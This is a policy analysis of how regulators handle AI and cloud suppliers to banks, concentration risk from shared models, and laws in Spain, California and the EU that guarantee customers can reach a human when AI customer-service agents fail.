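| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | 4 in July 2026 and 5 in November 2026 |
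| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, SAP, Deutsche Telekom | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg, BlackRock |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU authorities chose the 19 critical providers after collecting data on financial firms' technology contracts. They considered, among other things, how hard each supplier would be to replace. Designated companies can face audits, on-site inspections and duties to report incidents. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

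In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier only if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Wraight (2026) names all nine designated suppliers in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* and notes that the oversight covers only specific systemic services they provide.

These regimes partly cover AI models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators may be able to examine the servers and the network, but not necessarily Anthropic's changes to the model. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, these regimes don't give regulators access to the servers and network.

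This may change, as officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under DORA's direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). British MPs had recommended designating AI and cloud providers earlier that year, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The MPs also criticised the Bank of England for its "wait and see" approach to AI. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

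There is a reasonable case for waiting. If banks use a model mainly to summarise documents, its failure is a nuisance but doesn't threaten the financial system. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important to the business. But outside suppliers were involved in 53% of those systems, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

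Regulators could use impact tolerances to decide when to designate an AI provider. They could ask each large bank which of its important services would breach their tolerance if a given provider were down for two days. If several banks expected breaches from the same provider's outage, the case for designating it would be strong.

### Many banks, few models

Regulators worry about concentration because one failure could affect many banks at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers firms named. In June 2026, members of the Bank's AI advisory group heard that concentration comes from the nature of the technology, particularly models and computing power, and that firms have few alternatives (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

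A bank's backup plan can fail if every other bank needs the same backup at once. Suppose ten banks each have a contract with the same outside call centre for 200 emergency workers, and the call centre has 600 to spare. Any one bank can pass its test alone. If the model they all use fails, they need 2,000 workers between them and get an average of 60 each. Waymo's remote assistants fell behind in the San Francisco blackout for much the same reason. A joint exercise would expose the banks' shortage, which separate tests would miss.

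Banks that share a model can also make the same mistakes. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, has warned of firms reacting in the same way because they rely on similar models. She was talking about finance in general, but the same could happen in payment disputes. If a fraudster finds a story that persuades one bank's agent to pay, he can try it at every bank that uses the model. Each of those banks may also wrongly refuse an honest customer with an unusual claim.

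The natural remedy is for banks to use different models, but they can't easily tell what their providers have in common. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Most relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances.

### Cost, paperwork and self-set limits

Firms told the Bank of England that differing national rules on AI raise their compliance costs and slow adoption, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). They also described slow contract negotiations with AI suppliers. Both problems are harder on a small bank than on Barclays. Regulators could reduce them by accepting each other's tests of the same supplier.

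A usable fallback can cost little by comparison. Training the 25 employees in the example for two days a year, at £200 a day each, would cost £10,000. Keeping a second model ready costs more, as does tracing every system and supplier a service depends on. Tracing produces much of the paperwork firms dislike, but without it a bank may not discover that its chat window and emergency phone line use the same model.

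Planning for outages on paper is a waste when it replaces practice. A bank can write a 200-page plan for staff to take over disputes, then discover during an outage that none of them has a login for the disputes system. Regulators would learn more from an unannounced drill with a few hundred real cases than from the plan.

Some people also suspect that banks will stop checking supervised suppliers because supervision looks like official approval. The UK minister responsible, Rachel Blake, wrote in July 2026 that designating a supplier for supervision implies no judgement on its quality and doesn't reduce banks' own responsibilities (Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)). Although the legal position is clear enough, a bank's purchasing department may still find the designation reassuring.

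The most serious objection is that banks set their own tolerances. A bank that fears missing a one-day tolerance can choose three days instead. Industry groups help firms choose, and The Investment Association (2021) set up a working group to do so with support from the accountancy firm PwC. Shared methods make tolerances more consistent, but firms could also agree on ones that are easy to meet.

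Regulators reply that a bank knows its customers and systems better than they do, and that one limit wouldn't suit every service. They can also challenge a limit that looks too long, which makes it harder to weaken than the refund shop's objective, which the shop can lower whenever it likes. But the bank's customers can't challenge the limit, because the rules don't require the bank to publish it. If customers knew a bank allowed itself three days to refund stolen rent money, some would keep an account elsewhere, and the bank would have a reason to shorten the limit.

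## Laws that guarantee access to a person: Spain, California and the EU proposal

In Spain, every electricity supplier, airline and large shop must provide a person within three minutes in 95% of cases when customers ask for one. This limit is public, whereas a UK bank's customers can't look up how long it may leave them without help. California has passed a looser law than Spain's, with a 15-minute limit. The European Commission has proposed rules for AI agents that make contracts, and possibly a right to a human contact as well.

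### Spain's three minutes

The official text, from Spain's state gazette, is BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025). It applies to companies of any size that supply water, energy, post or passenger transport. It also applies to any other business selling to consumers that had at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. One of the three is enough, so the law would cover a refund shop with 40 employees if it sold €60 million of goods. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. (The preamble mentions six months, but the transitional rule gives them twelve.)

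The law protects anyone who has bought something, signed a contract or received a personal offer, as well as people whom a company signed up without their consent. It doesn't protect outsiders, so a neighbour whom a shop's AI agent wrongly reports for theft gets no right to speak to anyone there. The law also applies to the central government, but the preamble suggests that it covers public services only when they deal with people as customers, so a benefits office could probably still offer only a bot.

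Companies may not use answering machines or similar tools as their only customer service. A bot may answer, but it must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. That person must respond in real time and identify themselves.

In engineering terms, this is a service level objective written into law. The indicator is the share of requests for a person that someone answers in under three minutes, and the objective is 95%. Because the law sets the objective, the shop can't lower it as it could one it had set itself.

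Suppose 5,000 of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations include a request for a person. The error budget is then 250 late answers a month, or 3,000 a year. The law doesn't define the period for calculating the 95%, but companies must evaluate their service annually, which suggests a year. If so, the shop could leave 3,000 people waiting for hours in the week after Christmas and still comply, provided everyone else that year got through on time.

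The law is also ambiguous, because it requires companies to answer 95% of requests "de media" (on average) in under three minutes, which mixes a percentile with an average. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 900 wait one minute, 50 wait half an hour and 50 wait two hours. If 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes, the company fails, because only 90% did. If the company may average the shortest 950 waits, it passes with about two and a half minutes. The stricter reading fits the law's purpose better, but a company that fails it will surely argue for the other one.

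An accredited outside auditor must check the company's measurements every year, or every two years for some smaller firms, and the company must publish the audit on its website. The auditor must verify that the error in each measurement is no more than 5% of the true value. A company that answers only 90.5% of requests in time could therefore report 95% (0.905 × 1.05), even though 9.5% of customers waited too long, almost twice the 5% that the law allows. Still, few companies publish customer service figures this precise today. The law also makes the company prove that it complied, which matters because customers rarely have a record of how long they waited.

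Several other rules deal with what happens once someone answers:

- A customer who is unhappy with the first person can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same conversation or, if that would take more than three minutes, make contact the same working day.
- The company can't end a call because the customer has been waiting too long.
- It must give reasons for a refusal, answer every point the customer raised and avoid generic replies.
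- It can't send a satisfaction survey until it has resolved the matter.

The survey rule stops companies from easily getting good ratings by asking customers for feedback while they still believe the refund is coming.

The law also requires companies to settle most complaints within 15 working days and billing errors within five days. If a basic service such as electricity is cut off, the supplier has two hours to explain what it knows of the cause and estimate when the service will return. The customer with the broken coffee grinder might therefore speak to a clerk within three minutes but wait three weeks for a decision.

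Banks have their own, weaker rule. They must offer access to a person and may not rely only on bots, but they have to answer the phone only as quickly as their staff and equipment allow. The three-minute guarantee that covers a call about a parcel doesn't cover a call to a bank about stolen rent money. Banks are also exempt from the annual audits.

### California's 15 minutes

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. Like most Californian laws signed this year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs from Spain's law on almost every point:

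| | Spain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Basic services of any size, and other large companies | Companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Wait for a person | Under three minutes for 95% of requests | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Opening hours | Whenever the company sells | The company's regular service hours |
| Waits after that | Supervisor in the same conversation or the same working day | 15 minutes at a time, one hour in total |
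| Standard | The company must prove it complied | The company must make a good-faith effort |
| Computer outages | No special exception | Excused |

The final act allows 15 minutes, up from five in an earlier version of the bill. The option to schedule a call matters more than this change, because the company may choose it instead of connecting the customer right away, which makes the real limit one business day. Someone who asks for a person at 4 p.m. on a Friday may have to wait until 4 p.m. on Monday, or Tuesday if Monday is a holiday.

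An appointment can still be better than a queue, because it lets the customer get on with her day and spreads out the company's work, as callbacks do after an outage. But a call the next afternoon would be little use to someone standing at an airport or waiting for a dinner that never arrived, and the act doesn't distinguish urgent requests from ordinary ones. AB 578, an earlier Californian law, requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when the automated system can't solve their problem.

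A company meets California's good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. In effect, California assesses how a company plans its service, whereas Spain assesses the actual waiting times. A company whose customers regularly wait 40 minutes might therefore comply in California if its staffing forecast looked reasonable, as Commonwealth Bank presumably thought its own forecast did when it cut 45 jobs.

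Only public prosecutors can enforce the act, whereas California's SB 243 lets users of companion chatbots sue. The act's penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The act doesn't specify whether each customer who waits too long is a separate violation. If so, 1,000 late answers could cost a company almost $10 million. If a prosecutor can count only one violation per case, the penalty would be at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

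The exemptions are generous. Email, web forms and voicemail don't have to meet the 15-minute limit, and pharmacies may return a call within one business hour. Hospitals are exempt, even for billing, and so are credit bureaus. Exempting credit bureaus is hard to justify, since an error in a credit record can keep someone from getting a mortgage.

### When an outage suspends the duty

A company doesn't violate the Californian act if unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control prevent it from complying. A separate excuse covers "extraordinary or emergency situations", including IT or telecommunications outages. The second excuse doesn't mention control, so a company might rely on it even when its own careless update caused the outage. A prosecutor could respond that monthly outages aren't extraordinary.

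OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 lasted for most of a working day in California. Suppose a company sends both its chat and its phone calls through an agent that runs on OpenAI's model. During such an outage its customers can't ask for a person, and the company has a good excuse. A competitor that prepared better by keeping a separate phone line can still connect callers, so it has to make the usual effort and ends up with the heavier duty.

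The excuse has a reasonable purpose. If an earthquake cuts the phone lines, fining a company for missed calls would help nobody. But lawmakers could have suspended only the 15-minute limit and kept the duty to arrange an appointment once the systems were working again. They could also have denied the excuse to companies that could not answer calls without the AI agent.

Spain's law has no such exception for the three-minute rule, although its 5% margin would allow for a few bad days. It does let water, energy and telecoms suppliers answer everyone affected by a mass breakdown at the same time, through their website, app, email or social media. They must also reply, at least by text message, to anyone who reported the problem by a non-digital route. This is a sensible use of automation, because in a district-wide power cut, people mostly want to know when the power will be back.

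### Existing rights in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to human intervention since 2018. Article 22 applies when a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the result. A bank that automatically rejects a mortgage application clearly has to offer this, but a shop could argue that refusing €140 isn't significant enough.

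The right also applies only if the agent has made a decision. An agent that is down or keeps asking for an order number hasn't made one. A company normally has a month to respond to a request under Article 22, so people can use the right to appeal a decision but not to reach someone by phone right away.

Two newer EU laws come closer to that. Since June 2026, people who buy financial services online have been able to ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. This requirement covers marketplaces but not a shop that sells its own coffee grinders, because the shop isn't an intermediary.

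### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. Once they agree on a text and it enters into force, companies would have 12 months to prepare, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

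Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers without human involvement. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, says this includes both a shop's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. The article excludes financial services. When customers first use an agent, they must choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts, or none. They can change this choice at any time, and the trader would have to confirm it on a durable medium, such as an email, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

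If the customer lets her agent spend up to €200 per contract without asking, it can replace her grinder for €140. But if it misreads her instructions and puts 11 grinders in the basket for €1,540, it has to stop and show her the price and the seller. If she has chosen full autonomy, the order goes through. According to the recitals, she keeps her consumer rights, which for most online purchases include 14 days to withdraw. That protects her better than the American rule on electronic errors, which may not cover mistakes made by a customer's own agent.

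If the agent's provider earns a commission from the shop or has any other conflict of interest, the agent must disclose it and get the customer's confirmation, even if she has chosen full autonomy. William Fry's lawyers conclude that only agents without such conflicts could act without this confirmation. The rule is good, but it will irritate customers if most free agents are funded by commissions, and people who have to approve every purchase may stop reading what they approve.

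Article 27 reduces the information traders have to provide when both sides of a deal use automated systems. This spares traders from producing notices that only software would process. The risk is that no person on either side will have seen the terms when a dispute starts.

Article 26 gives the customer control over her own agent, but it doesn't help her reach a person at a shop whose agent has refused her a refund. Nothing in William Fry's account of Article 27 would help her do this either.

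It is still unclear whether another part of the proposal contains a general right to reach a person. In a press release from the Austrian Social Democrats, SPÖ (2026), the MEP Elisabeth Grossmann welcomed a planned right to a human contact person. She gave the example of passengers who seek compensation for a cancelled flight, get stuck in an endless chatbot loop and give up. The July 2025 consultation had already listed customer service bots among the problems with digital contracts, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The Commission also published a separate directive that would amend existing consumer contract law, so the right could be there instead of in the regulation.

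Grossmann's statement includes no deadline, opening hours or minimum company size, and the value of the right would depend on all of these. If the right falls under the regulation's chapter on digital fairness, a breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, a far stronger threat than California's $10,000.

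An EU right to reach a person could also weaken Spain's. The 2005 directive generally prevents member states from adding stricter rules in the area it covers, and the regulation carries over its substance. If the final text included the right but set no time limit, companies might argue that Spain could no longer enforce its three-minute limit. Spain would reply that its law regulates customer service quality, not unfair practices. The legislators could avoid years of litigation by stating that national time limits remain valid.

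### One customer, three calls

Suppose the shop is large enough that both the Spanish and the Californian laws apply to it, and the customer with the coffee grinder contacts it three times.

| What happens | Spain | California | Existing EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps asking for her order number | A person, usually within three minutes of her request | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment | Probably nothing |
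| The agent is down at 2 a.m. on a Sunday | A person, if the shop is taking orders | Nothing until service hours | Nothing |
| The shop won't honour a price the agent quoted | A supervisor, and a reasoned answer within 15 working days | A person, who may simply refuse | Human review, if the refusal is automated and significant enough |

In the first case, she has to ask for a person, because neither law requires an agent to detect that it is making no progress and transfer her to a clerk unprompted. Engineers, however, treat exhausted retries as a standard trigger for escalation. Confident customers will soon ask for a human, but people who are less sure of themselves, or who believe that the agent's answer is final, may never do so. Spain at least requires the bot to offer the option throughout the conversation, so she can see that it exists.

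Neither the Spanish nor the California law sets a standard for the handoff from an AI agent to a person. Companies don't have to pass on the agent's conversation, so a customer who reaches a clerk in two minutes may still have to repeat their order number. Spanish companies must train their operators and the people who design their bots, which should help a little.

The Spanish law is unusual in requiring an online shop's service hours to match the hours in which customers can buy something, which for most web shops means all day, every day. If the agent fails while the checkout still works, the shop needs someone to answer. If the checkout fails too, the shop could argue that it isn't open. The law's wording doesn't rule this out, but a court should reject the argument because a server crash doesn't change a shop's opening hours.

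In the third case, suppose the agent offered her a new grinder for €90 because hers had broken, and the shop now wants €140. Spain's definition of a customer includes someone who has received a personalised offer, and its definition of a complaint includes failure to carry out an offer. She can therefore demand a supervisor and a proper explanation. If the shop refuses, it must also tell her where she can take the dispute without going to court.

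But the law doesn't decide whether the €90 offer binds the shop. That still depends on contract law and on whether she can prove what the agent wrote. The shop must give her a receipt for her complaint if she asks, but the receipt only records her account of what the agent promised. In California, she would have the right to talk to someone, but the act doesn't require that person to read the chat in which the agent quoted the price or to have the authority to honour it.

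### The cost of keeping people available

Companies can reasonably object that a fast answer requires staff who are often idle. Call centres estimate how many they need with a formula from queueing theory. If requests arrive at random, the share of customers who wait longer than t minutes is about

C × e^(−(n − a)t/s),

where n is the number of staff, a is the number busy on average, s is the average length of a conversation and C is the chance of having to wait at all. With 60 requests an hour and six minutes for each, six people are busy on average. If the company has eight people on duty, 13% of customers wait longer than three minutes. With nine, only 4% do.

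| Requests an hour | Staff needed for 95% within three minutes | Staff needed for about 95% within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 7 |
| 600 | 65 | 62 |

Meeting Spain's limit instead of California's takes almost 30% more staff at the smaller company but only about 5% more at the larger one, because busy and quiet moments even out in a big team. A five-minute limit, as in the earlier Californian bill, would also take nine people at the smaller company. Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt small firms, as both laws mostly do, but a weak reason to allow a company with $500 million in revenue a 15-minute limit.

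Spain's rule on opening hours costs companies more than its three-minute limit on waiting. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four and a half full-time employees. If a clerk costs €30 an hour and three customers ask for a person during an eight-hour night, each conversation costs €80, compared with €6 for a 12-minute case on a busy afternoon. Companies can reduce this cost by sharing clerks through an outside firm, which the law allows. Three clerks could serve ten such shops at night within the three-minute limit, for about €24 a conversation. That is still four times the afternoon cost, for questions that could usually wait until morning.

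A related objection is that uniform deadlines ignore urgency. Three minutes is too long for a customer whose account is being emptied by a thief, and shorter than necessary for a routine product question. UK banks have to consider how soon an outage causes serious harm, which is more sensible in principle. But a single number is easy for customers to remember and for auditors to check, and it doesn't depend on a company's own view of what is urgent. Spain already varies its deadlines for settling a problem, from two hours for a power cut to 15 working days for an ordinary complaint. It could do the same for reaching a person, with a faster line for urgent cases and a callback in the morning for the rest.

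A strict limit on waiting can also make service worse if companies treat it as the only target. The cheapest way to meet it is to hire people who answer quickly but can't decide anything. Spain's right to speak to a supervisor makes this less attractive, because every useless first conversation may lead to a second one. Neither law sets a target for how many cases the person settles correctly.

Free services raise a different problem, because a company that earns nothing from most of its users can hardly employ people to talk to all of them. Spain's law applies to paid offers and to services that are free only as a temporary promotion. California's exclusion is wider, because it covers services with a free option that people can later pay to upgrade. On a broad reading, even a paying subscriber would have no right to speak to a person if the same service had a free version, which would go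 too far. The exclusion also applies regardless of how much people depend on a free service, and someone locked out of a free email account may lose far more than €140. For services like that, a small fee for speaking to a person, refunded if the company was at fault, might work better than a full exemption.

A right to reach a person lets a company use an agent for everyone who is happy with it, while protecting the minority whose cases go wrong. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and the most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Agents have improved a lot since then, so that figure may well be lower now. Some people argue that the right is unnecessary because agents are getting better and most customers only want a quick answer, but the worry about reaching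 a person doesn't depend on how good the average answer is.

The customer also knows better than the agent how much an error would hurt her. When the agent weighs that risk against a clerk's time, it can only guess whether she can easily spare the €140 or needs it for next week's food. She can simply tell the shop by asking for a person. Companies can fairly reply that she doesn't pay for the clerk, so she may also ask when very little is at stake. The shop can discourage such requests by having an agent that is quick and usually right, but it shouldn't hide the button for reaching a person.

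Customers' own agents may soon make this harder. If a customer's agent can wait in the queue and call her when a clerk answers, a long wait will no longer put her off, and companies will receive many more requests for a person. Her agent could also ask for a clerk at ten shops at once to compare their offers. The Spanish law gives consumers the right to reach a person and doesn't mention software acting for them. A company could reasonably ask the customer to join once a clerk is free, but refusing to let her agent hold her place would make her waste her own time waiting.
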